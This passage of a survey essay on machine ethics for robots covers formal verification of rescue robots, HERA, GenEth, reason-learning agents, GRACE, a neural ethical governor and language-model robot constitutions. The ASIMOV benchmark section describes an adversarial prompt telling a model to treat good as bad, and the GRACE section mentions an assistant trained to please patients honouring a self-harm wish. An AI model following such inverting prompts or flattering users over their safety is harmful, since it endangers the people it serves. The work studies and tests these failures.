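- **Second Law.** If the robot chooses an option that is worse for obedience than another, the other would put the human in more danger.
- **Third Law.** If the robot chooses an option that is more dangerous for itself than another, the other would be worse for the human's safety or for obedience.

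All three held for two options. With three options there are three pairs to compare, and the number of combinations rises from 27 to 19,683. The researchers stopped that run after a week.

Many of these combinations could never occur. AJPF had been free to suppose that option 1 was better than option 2, option 2 better than option 3, and option 3 better than option 1. No option is best in such a circle, so the agent chooses none, and an attempt to prove that it always chooses something failed quickly. The researchers then added the assumption that the comparisons are consistent. This ruled out circles, and the checks finished:

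| Property | Two options | Three options, with assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| First Law | 43 seconds | 64 hours 10 minutes |
| Second Law | 48 seconds | 72 hours 33 minutes |
| Third Law | 52 seconds | 76 hours 19 minutes |
| States explored for each property | 1,192 | 1,708,076 |

The proof that the agent always chooses one of the three options took about three days. All the verification ran on an ordinary desktop computer and did not slow the robot down.

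In a supplement, Bremner and colleagues argue on paper that the ranking is consistent because distances and times are themselves consistently ordered. They assume that no two options ever have exactly the same distance or time. If two options tied on everything, the robot would choose neither. Exact ties are unlikely with real measurements, but the team leaves removing the assumption to future work. They also suggest a monitor to detect when the deployed robot meets conditions outside those assumed in the proof.

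### What the model checker proved

Verification shows that the agent's choice follows the rules given its beliefs, but not that those beliefs are true. If the tracking cameras lose the human, or the human is actually heading for B, the robot can make a verified choice that does not help anyone. Bremner and colleagues acknowledge this limit, saying that verification can show only that the robot's "actions are taken for the right reasons".

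The verification also left part of the program unchecked. AJPF took the result of each comparison as given, so it never examined the code that compares the distances. If a programmer had reversed an inequality sign there, the robot would have preferred options that put people in more danger, and all three properties would still have passed. Such a mistake is easy to make, and the published definitions themselves use one symbol in both directions. The printed formula for the Third Law also swaps danger to the human with danger to the robot, though this is probably only a misprint. As printed, the formula describes a choice the robot never makes, so it would pass whatever the robot did about its own safety.

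Bremner and colleagues wrote that checking three options was enough because the planner adds three, but their robot ranked five in its rescues, the planner's three and the controller's two. The result very probably extends to five, because the properties compare only two options at a time and a consistent ranking of any length has a best option. However, AJPF did not check the five-option case.

The translation also adds some doubt, because AJPF checked a model of the Python program rather than the program itself. For full assurance, the team recommended a model checker that works directly on Python.

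### The 2015 grid

*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* reports the first attempt to verify a consequence engine, which had much larger gaps than these. The 2014 e-puck robots chose actions by adding up numbers. To make the engine checkable, the researchers turned this arithmetic into logical reasoning about how bad an outcome was and who suffered it, as *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) explains. They therefore verified a different program from the one that had controlled the robots.

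Verification also needed a simpler world, a five-by-five grid with a hole in its centre. The robot could move to any square in one step, and each of two humans had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at each step. AJPF proved that the robot always reached its goal. It could not prove that nobody fell, because the hole was sometimes between the robot and the person in danger. It did prove that nobody fell if the robot believed that a person was in danger and that it had a safe path to them.

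A second program, PRISM, then calculated that human 1 never fell into the hole and human 2 fell in 71.875% of the time. The simulated robot therefore always saved at least one person and saved both about 28% of the time, whereas the real e-puck had saved at least one in 58% of runs and both in 9%. The difference came from the crude grid, so PRISM's figures were almost no guide to the laboratory results, though they were exact for the grid itself. The simulated robot always began by moving to the same far corner, which put the hole between it and human 2. In the laboratory, small differences in when and where the e-pucks started had decided the result.

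The researchers had more success when they removed the grid and checked the engine alone. They gave it four abstract actions, each of which might or might not lead to a fall or a collision for the human or the robot, and AJPF tried every combination. This check proved that the engine selects an action that leads to the human falling into the hole only if all the other actions would too. The 2019 study applied the same method to rules extracted automatically from the robot's code.

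### Are they the right rules?

A program can follow its rules perfectly even if the rules are bad. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) holds that only careful and expensive experiments can show whether a robot's ethical sense is correct. Model checking can partly verify this if someone knows the right choice in a particular scene.

Louise Dennis, a computer scientist at the University of Manchester, and colleagues developed a way for an uncrewed aircraft to rank plans ethically when its normal plans fail. The aircraft treats harm to people as the worst violation, followed by harm to animals, damage to itself and damage to property. Dennis's *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning* describes how it compares two plans. It ignores the concerns that both violate and prefers the plan whose worst remaining violation is less serious. If the worst violations are equally serious, it prefers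 the plan with fewer. In one case, the aircraft chose to turn left and damage itself and airport equipment, rather than turn right and risk hitting people or carry on and risk a collision with a crewed aircraft.

For an emergency landing, the team varied the available landing sites and checked that the aircraft used a public road only when there was no empty field. This tests the rules as well as the code, because a person decided in advance that the field was the right choice. According to *Formal Raising* (2026), Ghosh and Smith have also combined model checking with deontic logic in a drone case study, and their method allows for changing surroundings and several agents.

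Such a check is needed even if the people affected have read the rules and approved them. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) describe a smart home that followed the doctrine of double effect and let its residents stay in a fire. Its designers gave the residents' safety a value of 10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because lighting uses electricity. At night, the residents needed the lights on to see their way out. The doctrine forbids using a bad effect as a means to a good one, and having the lights on counted as bad, so the home would not evacuate.

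Each entry in this model looks reasonable, and most people would probably have approved it. The researchers had not noticed the problem and could not agree on how to solve it. They now lean towards separating the light from its electricity use. People need the light to escape, but the electricity use is only a side effect, which the doctrine allows. Checking whether the home evacuates people in every fire, by day and by night, would expose the mistake even if nobody had foreseen it.

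### HERA: several principles for one case

The smart home's reasoning came from HERA, a software library for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents". Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, designed it to judge the same case by several ethical principles. A programmer describes the case as a causal model, which lists the possible actions, their consequences, what causes what, what the agent intends, and how good or bad each item is. HERA then checks whether an action meets the conditions of each principle. Three of the principles are:

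- **Utilitarian.** An action is permissible if no alternative has a higher total value.
- **Pareto.** An action is permissible unless some alternative improves on it in one respect without being worse in another.
- **Double effect.** The conditions are roughly those that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord automated.

Lindner and colleagues tried these on three dilemmas. In the first, a bystander can switch a trolley away from five people and towards one. In the second, the crew of a sinking boat can throw the biggest person overboard to save three others. In the third, a care robot can falsely tell an elderly man that it will go to the junkyard unless he exercises more.

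| Action | Utilitarian | Pareto | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the switch | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Throw the person overboard | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Lie to the man | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |

The principles also differ on whether doing nothing is permissible. The utilitarian principle forbids it in all three cases. The Pareto principle forbids it only in the boat case, where the biggest person dies either way and three more people die if nothing is done. Double effect does not apply to inaction in these models.

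The verdict on the lie is easy to explain, because the man's false belief is bad and is also the means of improving his health. The verdict on the boat is stranger, since many people would say that throwing someone overboard clearly uses a death as a means. HERA permits this because it counts an action as the cause of a death only if the person would otherwise have lived. By this test, somebody who shoots a passenger on a sinking ship does not cause their death if the passenger would have drowned anyway. More elaborate definitions of causation exist, but Lindner and colleagues considered them irrelevant to their purpose.

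HERA has no rule for choosing between principles when they conflict. Its designers saw advantages in this, since an action that passes several principles may be acceptable to more people, and a robot that gets conflicting answers can hesitate and ask. Their robot IMMANUEL states its verdict and the condition that failed, for example that a lie would use a bad means. Leaving conflicts unresolved suits a robot that discusses dilemmas with people, but a robot with six seconds to reach a stove would need a way to settle them.

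HERA can also handle uncertainty about what people value. In one example, a robot starts out unsure whether cakes and deaths are good or bad. After seeing someone praise a cake and someone condemn a death, it assigns a probability of 80% to baking being permissible under the utilitarian principle and 96% under the Pareto principle.

A later version of HERA added Immanuel Kant's rule that nobody may be used merely as a means. In *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018), an action is permissible only if it is meant to benefit everyone it uses as a means. In *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues put HERA into an agent called Juno, which runs a smart home and changes its values with the situation. At night, for instance, being able to see is worth nothing to people who are asleep. When noisy children disturb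 a parent, the utilitarian Juno switches on a video game to keep them quiet. The Kantian Juno does so if the parent is wrapping the children's presents, because the children benefit, but not if the parent wants to watch television.

AJPF proved that both versions attempt an evacuation whenever they believe there is a fire, whatever else changes. The property requires only that they do so eventually, so a home that waited an hour would also satisfy it.

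### Bargaining inside one robot

The rankings so far cover outcomes for people in general, but a robot in a public place often has to choose between two people who both want its help. *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, 2026) bases this choice on the users' values. Each user ranks reasons for giving somebody priority from 1 to 5, and the ranks apply to everybody, not only to the user who set them.

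In their example, a robot in a shopping mall is guiding Alice, who has a small child and urgently needs a bathroom. Bob, who is elderly, interrupts to ask the way to the pharmacy.

| Reason for precedence | Alice's rank | Bob's rank |
|---|---|---|
| Having a small child | 4 | 5 |
| Urgency | 3 | 3 |
| Being elderly | 2 | 4 |
| **Total for Alice's needs** | **7** | **8** |
| **Total for Bob's needs** | **2** | **4** |

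The robot plays both sides of a negotiation. It first makes an offer on behalf of Bob, the person interrupting, and gives his age as a reason. By Alice's ranks, this offer is worth 2 and her own needs are worth 7, so her side rejects it. The robot then makes an offer on Alice's behalf that mentions her child. By Bob's ranks, this offer is worth 5 and his own needs are worth 4, so his side accepts and the robot continues to the bathroom. If an offer fails, the other side replies by revealing one more reason. When a side has no reasons left, the negotiation ends and the robot applies a default such as first come, first served. Emergencies can override this procedure.

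The order in which the robot reveals the reasons can change the outcome. Suppose Bob was there first and Alice interrupts. If the robot begins with her urgency, it scores 3 against 4 by Bob's ranks. He has only one reason, so the protocol ends without a deal and he keeps the robot, although by his own values Alice should go first. Comparing the totals directly would avoid this. Revealing reasons gradually protects privacy when two robots negotiate, but here one robot already holds both profiles. Reichert and colleagues protect the users mainly by deleting the loser's data afterwards.

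The researchers tested the system with ten fictional users and a simulated TIAGo, a wheeled robot with an arm. Each pair of users met twice, so that each interrupted the other once, making 90 cases. All 90 results matched those the researchers had worked out by hand from the same profiles. This shows that the program applies the method correctly, but not that real users would find the results fair. Decisions took between 1 and 1.6 seconds, even with 100 reasons per profile, and about a second of that was spent starting the software for the second user. The researchers did not test the system with three or more users, although the method could combine several two-person negotiations.

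The framework also goes back to adding up numbers. By Alice's full list of ranks, a person in a hurry who dislikes crowds scores 3 + 3 = 6 and goes ahead of a person with a health condition, who scores 5, although Alice put health first. An ordered comparison like the Nao's would put the person with the health condition first, however many lesser reasons the other person had. Letting small reasons add up may be acceptable for a queue at a mall, where a mistake makes somebody wait a few more minutes.

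## Learning the rules from cases and correction

Designers wrote most of the rules discussed so far by hand, and the smart home that let its residents stay inside during a fire shows how a rule that looks reasonable can fail. A program can instead learn rules from particular cases. Ethicists who disagree about moral theory often agree about what someone should do in a given situation, and the program can look for a rule that fits their judgments.

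Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Anderson, a philosopher, have worked on machines that learn ethical rules from cases since the mid-2000s. They started from the philosopher David Ross's seven prima facie duties, which include keeping commitments and avoiding harm. Ross gave no rule for deciding which duty takes priority when two conflict, so the Andersons tried to have a machine learn one. In an early system called MedEthEx, the Andersons and Armen used a type of dilemma in which three duties could combine in 18 ways. The system needed only four training cases to produce a principle that covered the rest.

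### From judged cases to a principle

Their later program, GenEth, builds a principle through a dialogue with an ethicist. Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, illustrate it with a car that can take over from its driver. The ethicist describes each action by a list of whole numbers, one per duty. A positive number means that the action satisfies the duty, and a negative number means that it violates it. In one case, the driver keeps drifting out of the lane with nothing ahead:

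| Duty | Take control | Leave the driver in control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent collisions | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Stay in lane | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Respect the driver's autonomy | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Keep to the speed limit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prevent imminent harm to people | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ethicist decides that the car should take control. The last column then becomes a positive example, and the same column with its signs reversed becomes a negative one.

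GenEth learns from these examples by inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that searches for logical rules covering all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. A principle consists of clauses, each setting minimum values for some of the differences. One action is preferable to another if the differences between them satisfy at least one clause. GenEth starts with minimums so low that every example passes, and raises them until no negative example does. If this also excludes a positive example, GenEth adds another clause to cover that example.

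Suppose the first case is a driver who changes lanes to avoid an object. The ethicist would leave this driver in control, which is better for autonomy by 2 and equal on everything else. One clause is enough: the difference in autonomy must be at least −1. The drifting driver breaks this rule, because there the right action is worse for autonomy by 2. With both cases, GenEth arrives at:

(lane ≥ −1 and autonomy ≥ −1) or lane ≥ 1

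The first clause covers the lane change, and the second covers the drifting driver. Four more cases, including a driver who speeds to get a passenger to hospital, bring the principle to five clauses:

1. lane ≥ 1
2. collisions ≥ 1
3. harm ≥ 1
4. speed limit ≥ 1 and harm ≥ −1
5. lane, autonomy, speed limit and harm all ≥ −1

"Harm" and "collisions" here stand for the duties to prevent them, so higher is better.

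If two cases have identical numbers but opposite verdicts, GenEth detects the contradiction. The ethicist must then correct a verdict, add a duty that distinguishes the cases, or use a wider scale. This is useful because it makes ethicists say exactly what they disagree about, but they can also make almost any set of verdicts consistent by adding duties. The Andersons preferred clauses to numerical weights because they had proved that simple weights cannot capture how duties interact, and because a robot can explain a choice by citing the clause it used and the cases behind it.

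However, the five clauses give a contradictory result in a case outside the six. Suppose someone steps into the road, and the driver swerves into an empty lane. The car could take control and steer back, which would keep it in its lane but hit the person. If the ethicist scores both differences as 2, steering back satisfies clause 1, which sets no minimum for harm, and swerving satisfies clause 3. Each action is therefore preferable to the other, and a car that treated this as a tie could choose either.

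Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases do not cover everything and expect more cases to refine the principle. But the problem comes from GenEth's method, which keeps each clause as general as the examples allow. A clause therefore applies in situations where it should not until an ethicist thinks of a case that rules them out.

### Ranking the actions of an eldercare robot

With the roboticist Vincent Berenz, the Andersons used a learned principle to control a Nao robot that looks after an older person. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017), in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, list ten things it can perceive, such as a low battery, a refused medicine or a person who has not moved for a long time. From these perceptions the robot fills in a table with six actions and seven duties. In one example, the three duties concerning harm, lack of interaction and immobility are at 0 for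 every action, and the others are:

| Action | Honour commitments | Stay ready | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge battery | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind about medicine | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage with the person | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn the person | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify an overseer | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Look for a task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The robot ranks the actions by its principle and carries out the top one, which here is the reminder. Reminding is the only action that honours a commitment, and this principle puts that ahead of charging the battery or looking for something useful to do.

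The numbers change over time. *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015) describes an earlier prototype. An overseer enters when the medicine is due, how much harm missing it could do, and how many hours that harm would take to develop, along with the same information about the medicine's benefits. In the paper's hypothetical example, a care-home resident is busy talking when the reminder comes. The robot accepts a delay at first, because respecting his autonomy matters more than a small benefit. It returns when he will soon be in pain, and when he ignores it again, it tells a nurse.

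A robot that ranks all its actions in this way can start to help someone. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) reports that the method has run on hardware as well as in simulation. But the prototype relied on the overseer to enter how harmful a missed dose would be. If the overseer enters "none" for a heart medicine, the robot will keep accepting delays.

### How ethicists judged GenEth

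Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth by asking five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and driving. Of the 140 answers, 123 (88%) matched the program's. The rate is 85% without the project's own ethicist, who was one of the five and whose answers all matched. The ethicists disagreed on 11 questions, but a majority always gave the same answer as the program. They disagreed most about whether a health worker should try again to change a patient's mind.

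This is decent evidence that ethicists agree about such cases, but it is a weak test of what the program learned. About 60% of the questions were training cases, for which the program always returns the verdict it was given. The new driving questions, such as one about a driver only slightly over the speed limit, closely resembled the old ones. The ethicists also answered questions posed in words, so the test did not check whether a robot could assign the right numbers from its own sensors.

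The choice of teacher matters as much as the algorithm. Graham (2018), in *Personal robots are coming into your home*, quotes Susan Anderson as saying that robots should learn from ethicists, because ordinary humans have "a pretty bad record". The Andersons add that machines should not make decisions where ethicists disagree. This is sensible advice for someone choosing where to use a robot, but it is harder for the robot to follow, because it would have to detect when a familiar task becomes disputed. Chen, Arkin and colleagues, in *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*, instead accept the disagreement and give their robot cases drawn from several ethical frameworks.

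### The objection to ethics as reward

Many robots now use reinforcement learning. The robot tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, rejects the obvious way to make such a robot ethical, which is to reward good conduct and penalise bad conduct.

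Dargasz's example is a robot that carries packages across a narrow bridge. It can knock people off the bridge, and it can rescue people who have fallen into the river and would otherwise drown. Suppose the robot loses 10 points for pushing someone off and gains 6 for each rescue. If one person is drowning and somebody blocks the way, the robot will wait, because pushing past would total −4. If two people are drowning, the total is +2 and the robot will push. This decision follows from numbers that somebody chose separately, even though nobody decided that saving two people justifies endangering a third.

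Dargasz objects that rewards put a value on outcomes and therefore commit the robot to consequentialism, although philosophers dispute whether every moral theory can be restated in consequentialist terms. Dargasz also objects that the robot resolves moral conflicts implicitly, through the sizes of its rewards, so designers have no direct control over the result. The second objection seems stronger. A designer could build in something more like a duty by penalising the push itself, whatever its outcome. But enough rescues would still outweigh any finite penalty, and the designer might not notice how many it would take.

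Dargasz also objects to fixed rules because they commit the robot to deontological ethics. People who are unsure which moral theory is right can still act on reasons, such as the fact that somebody is drowning. Dargasz wanted a robot that could do the same.

### An agent that learns reasons from a judge

The resulting design adds a reasoning unit to a reinforcement learner. Its rules have the form "if this fact is true, the agent has this duty", and they follow the philosopher John Horty's logic of defaults, in which a stronger reason can defeat a weaker one. The agent starts with no moral rules at all. At each step:

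1. It receives a list of the morally relevant facts that are currently true, such as "someone is in the water".
2. It finds the rules that these facts trigger. Two duties conflict if no available action satisfies both. A higher-ranked rule then defeats the lower one, and if neither ranks higher, the agent picks one at random.
3. If a remaining rule sets a goal, such as a rescue, a network trained for that goal takes over. If the remaining rules only forbid things, a filter removes the forbidden actions and the delivery program chooses among the rest.
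4. If a "moral judge" objects to the action, the judge names the duty the agent neglected and the fact that gave rise to it. The agent adds this rule and ranks it above every rule that was guiding it at the time.

The rescue network learns from a reward, but only how to reach a drowning person. The rules and their ranking determine whether it should try.

Dargasz built a prototype and tested it in simulated bridge worlds, where it learned the intended reasons and acted on them. The judge was a program with its own rules, so somebody had still written the ethics by hand, but in the judge instead of the agent. The experiment shows that the agent can learn from a consistent judge, but not how well it would learn from a human one.

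The update in step 4 has a flaw that a human judge could easily trigger. For example, an agent that has learned not to push people off the bridge might ignore a drowning person while somebody else is standing on the bridge, well out of the way. The judge objects that it should have attempted a rescue. The agent adds that rule, but also ranks it above the rule against pushing, because that rule was active at the time. Later, when someone does block the route to a drowning person, the agent may push them into the river, although the judge never considered that choice.

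If the judge then objects to the push, the procedure as printed adds the opposite ranking without deleting the first. Each rule now outranks the other, so in the next conflict they defeat each other and the agent carries on delivering its package. Further objections about the same two duties would not help, because the agent no longer has an active rule for the correction to outrank. Two judges with different views could produce the same deadlock.

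Once rescue ranks above not pushing, that order stays the same whether one person is drowning or five, and however likely the person on the bridge is to die. Dargasz discusses this neglect of consequences and probabilities and suggests that later versions could use expected outcomes to set priorities.

### GRACE and the therapy assistant

Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, extend this design, on which Dargasz also worked, to AI agents of almost any kind. They object that current agents mix two questions, what is useful and what is right, in a single learned policy, so nobody can inspect or challenge the moral part separately. GRACE divides the work:

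- **The moral module** applies a set of reasons and priorities, called a reason theory, to work out which types of action are permissible, such as "protect this information".
- **The decision-making module** contains the original AI agent, which chooses a specific action of a permitted type.
- **The guard** checks that the specific action really is of that type, and blocks it if not.
- **The moral advisor**, who could be a person or a committee, reviews what the agent did. An objection consists of the action taken, the type of action expected instead, and the reason.

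The worked example is an imaginary therapy assistant based on a language model. It begins with two rules, to protect private information and to follow the patient's explicit wishes, and the second has priority.

A patient writes that he is going to the park to hurt himself. The first rule applies because his location is private, but the second does not because he has expressed no wish. The moral module permits only actions that keep his location private, which rules out telling the emergency services where he is. The decision-making module takes no action, and the guard approves.

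The advisor objects that the assistant should have reported the danger because the harm was foreseeable. The moral module has no rule requiring this, so it adds "if harm is foreseeable, report it" and ranks the new rule above the privacy rule, the only one that had applied. If the moral module had already required a report, it would have passed the correction to whichever other module caused the error.

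A second message is the same except that the patient asks the assistant not to intervene, so all three rules now apply. Reporting outranks privacy, but nobody has ranked it against following the patient's wishes, so the moral module permits both reporting and not intervening and leaves the choice to the decision-making module. In the example, that module chooses to call for help, and the guard would block the call if the number did not belong to an emergency service.

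The example ends well only because the original AI agent made the right choice. GRACE is designed to take moral decisions out of that agent, but here it leaves the most serious one to the agent. An assistant whose training rewarded it for pleasing patients might have respected his wish. Passing an unresolved conflict to the advisor before acting would be safer, if the advisor could answer in time.

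The correction also came too late for the first patient. Jahn and colleagues accept that professional codes could supply some rules in advance, but argue that no list could cover everything that happens in therapy. This is probably true, but a duty to act on a threat of self-harm would be among the first rules anyone listed.

Jahn and colleagues worked through this example on paper. They also cite two proof-of-concept programs, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models. They are developing a full version and plan to study how well it can use advice from real human overseers. They acknowledge that the quality of a reason theory depends on the quality of the feedback. The update rule has the same flaw as Dargasz's, because a new reason outranks every rule that applied in the criticised case, even rules it did not conflict with.

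### A learned risk score for robot arms

A third way to learn from cases is to train a neural network on a large number of them and use its verdict directly. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, propose this for robot arms. Like Arkin's governor, theirs can block an action, but it starts from a written description of the task. A small language model called DistilBERT, which they trained on everyday examples of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, estimates the probability p that the task is unacceptable. The governor then calculates a risk:

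R = 0.6p + 0.2(1 − m) + 0.2V

Here m is the larger of the probabilities of "acceptable" and "unacceptable", and V is their variance. If R is below a threshold, the arm carries out the task; otherwise it moves to a safe position. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut also write about verifying obligations symbolically, but the only symbolic part of their algorithm is this comparison with a threshold.

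With two categories, R always rises when p rises. It is roughly 0.2, 0.4 and 0.55 for p = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The formula's terms for uncertainty and variance therefore never change which of two tasks counts as riskier, and any threshold for R gives the same decisions as some threshold for p alone.

The model classified 73% of 2,782 examples correctly. It missed 419 of the 1,285 unacceptable actions, almost a third, and wrongly flagged 324 of the 1,497 acceptable ones. During training, its error on new examples roughly tripled, from 0.55 to 1.75 on the paper's measure, while its error on the training examples fell almost to zero, a sign that it was memorising them. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut describe the governor as a conservative safety filter, which is hard to reconcile with the number of unacceptable actions it missed. Lowering the threshold would catch more of them but also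 interrupt more harmless work.

The paper calls the system real-time and low-latency but reports no response times. The tests used simulated task descriptions, and trials on real robots are left to future work. The governor judges only the description, so "pass the scissors" gets the same score for an adult as for a toddler unless the text identifies the recipient. The governor is meant to complement the sensors that detect physical hazards, and at this accuracy it could not replace them.

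### What learning adds to hand-written rules

The first three systems learn only how reasons connect to duties and which duty comes first. People still supply the morally relevant concepts. An ethicist tells GenEth which duties matter, and Dargasz's agent receives a list of relevant facts. If nothing in the robot can detect that a person is frightened, no judge can teach it to treat fear as a reason. In the bridge example, the agent learns two rules and one priority, which a programmer could write in a few minutes.

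Learning is more useful when there are many duties and people can judge individual cases but can't state the priorities in advance. The eldercare robot, with its seven duties, is a plausible example. An ethicist may find it easy to say whether the robot should remind someone now or charge first, but very hard to write a formula covering every combination. MedEthEx needed only four judgements for 18 combinations, which saved considerable effort if the other 14 results were right.

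Hand-written rules also depend on people, so the main question is when someone can catch a mistake. A principle written as clauses can be checked before anyone uses it. For the driving example, a program could check every combination of differences and list those in which each action is preferable to the other. That list would include the swerving driver, and an ethicist could then judge the case. This would be a small extension of GenEth, which already suggests what kind of case to add next.

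If a reason theory changes after every correction, each new rule needs such a check before it takes effect. The same applies if a program writes the amendments, as with some robot constitutions. The most helpful step would be to show the judge what else a correction would change. A judge who read "this will also allow the robot to push people off the bridge" could accept the new duty and refuse the new priority. The robot-arm governor doesn't allow this kind of selective correction, because its moral judgement lies in the weights of a neural network. A supervisor who found a mistake could only move the threshold or retrain the network.

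## Robots run by language models: written constitutions and safety benchmarks

A supervisor could correct the robot-arm governor only by retraining a network or changing a threshold. If a language model directs the robot, the supervisor can instead add a sentence to the model's instructions. This became practical once a single model could read the instructions, interpret camera images and plan the robot's work.

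### A model that plans and a model that moves

Google DeepMind has divided the control of its robots between two neural networks since at least *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025). As Parada (2026) explains in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, one network is a reasoning model that handles both language and images. It takes the user's request, observes the room, works out the steps and tracks progress until the task is finished. The other, a vision-language-action model, turns each step into motor commands. When asked to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf, a humanoid called Apollo 2 walks to the table, picks up the can and carries it to the bin.

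This design resembles the hybrid architecture of the 1990s, with a slow planner above fast controllers. But Arkin's planner worked from a stored map and stopped once the behaviours were running, whereas the reasoning model continuously monitors the task and can change the plan when a step fails. The older layers were also code that programmers wrote and could read. Both layers are now trained networks, so an ethical governor would have no list of true and false statements to check unless someone added a program to produce one.

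The newest version, Gemini Robotics 2.5, came out on 10 November 2026. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026), Apollo 2 robots used it on working production lines in Hungary and Germany. They moved loose metal brackets from bins to trays, in the order needed for each car, with a 96% success rate. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) reports that the robots corrected deviations without human help. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots* reports that the system runs on cloud servers, which delays its commands.

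General-purpose language models can control robots too. For *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, published in November 2026, Artificial Analysis let several models practise with a simulated humanoid, then tested them on ten household and industrial tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, succeeding in 61 of 100 test episodes. Performance depends heavily on how engineers connect the model to the robot. In July 2026, Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they had to control the joints themselves, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. In *Robot-Use Agents*, Phillip Isola expects engineers to overcome the models' slow thinking and network delays, but warns that established robotic systems may be more reliable where safety is critical.

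### Rules of conduct in the prompt

When roboticists were asked in 2009 why they could not build Asimov's laws into robots, they replied that the laws "are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Rules for a language model can stay in English. Engineers put the robot constitution at the start of the model's prompt, the input it responds to, and the model interprets the rules again in each new situation.

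Google's AutoRT (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) was an early example of a robot system with a written constitution. People wrote its rules by hand, covering safety and what the robots' bodies could do, and the language model checked its plans against them. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) argued that handwritten rules miss many rare dangers. They had models write the rules from examples instead, and built the ASIMOV benchmark to test the results.

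General rules can cover many situations when a capable model interprets them. One generated rule requires the robot to identify and deal with potential hazards, particularly those involving fire or electricity. That rule would probably be enough for the parcel robot to keep its load away from a fire door.

### Where the ASIMOV questions come from

The benchmark's questions are mainly about whether an instruction is undesirable in a given situation. For the questions with pictures, Sermanet and colleagues started with harmless video frames of homes and offices. A model described a change that would make the scene dangerous, such as adding a chainsaw to a table, and an image generator edited the frame to match. The model then generated several contexts for the new picture, with good, bad and neutral instructions for each. For example, picking up the chainsaw to cut off a table leg may be appropriate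 for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler clearing the dining table.

Because a model can often answer such questions from the words alone, the researchers wrote by hand 159 more instructions that make sense only with the picture, such as placing a finger under an object.

For another set of questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro turned reports from American emergency departments into scenes told by the injured person. In one, a man slicing carrots on a mandoline might forget to use the guard. The remaining questions are dilemmas, many of them from science fiction. Human raters labelled 1,140 of the 2,273 instructions in the validation set, and a model's score is the percentage of its answers that match theirs. A high score therefore means that the model's answers reflect the raters' common sense, which is useful for everyday safety but does not settle questions on which people disagree.

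### Generating and amending a constitution

Each invented scene also produced rules, such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being" from the chainsaw picture. The most successful method for combining thousands of these rules went through the list and kept a rule only if it added something new and caused no ethical conflict.

A model then amended the resulting rules. For each rule, it generated a case the rule handled badly and wrote an amendment to deal with that case, repeating the process up to ten times in the tests. Asimov's First Law, for example, might stop a robot surgeon from performing a life-saving operation because surgery injures the patient, so the amendment required the robot to minimise harm.

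Sermanet and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to compare 339 constitutions under two conditions. In the normal condition, the model judged the instructions without added direction. In the adversarial condition, the researchers prompted it to treat good as bad and bad as good, but to follow its constitution strictly if it had one.

| Constitution | Characters | Normal | Adversarial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
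| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's three laws, amended ten times | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| 32 rules from science fiction, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 rules from images, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The 128 amended rules scored highest, at 84.3%, almost 26 points above the result with no constitution. Most of that lead comes from the adversarial condition, where the comparison is unfair because a model without a constitution had nothing to follow except the order to reverse its judgement. In the normal condition the lead was 4.1 points, and the three-word constitution "Do no harm" scored 86.3%, only 1.4 points below the amended rules. With about a thousand labelled questions and hundreds of constitutions compared, chance could easily produce a gap that small.

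The adversarial condition is still useful for comparing constitutions, because it indicates how much the outcome depends on the text rather than the model's own values. A rule against leaving a fenced area means the same to a malicious reader as to a kind one, unlike a rule to act like a good person. This favours long, specific constitutions. But Sermanet and colleagues want people to review and edit a constitution before a robot uses it, and few people could check this 298,000-character constitution (roughly 50,000 words) for contradictions.

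Amending the constitutions raised the average score of one set of 32 rules from 68.7% to 80.6% but made Asimov's laws perform worse, perhaps because vaguer wording gave the adversarial model more freedom.

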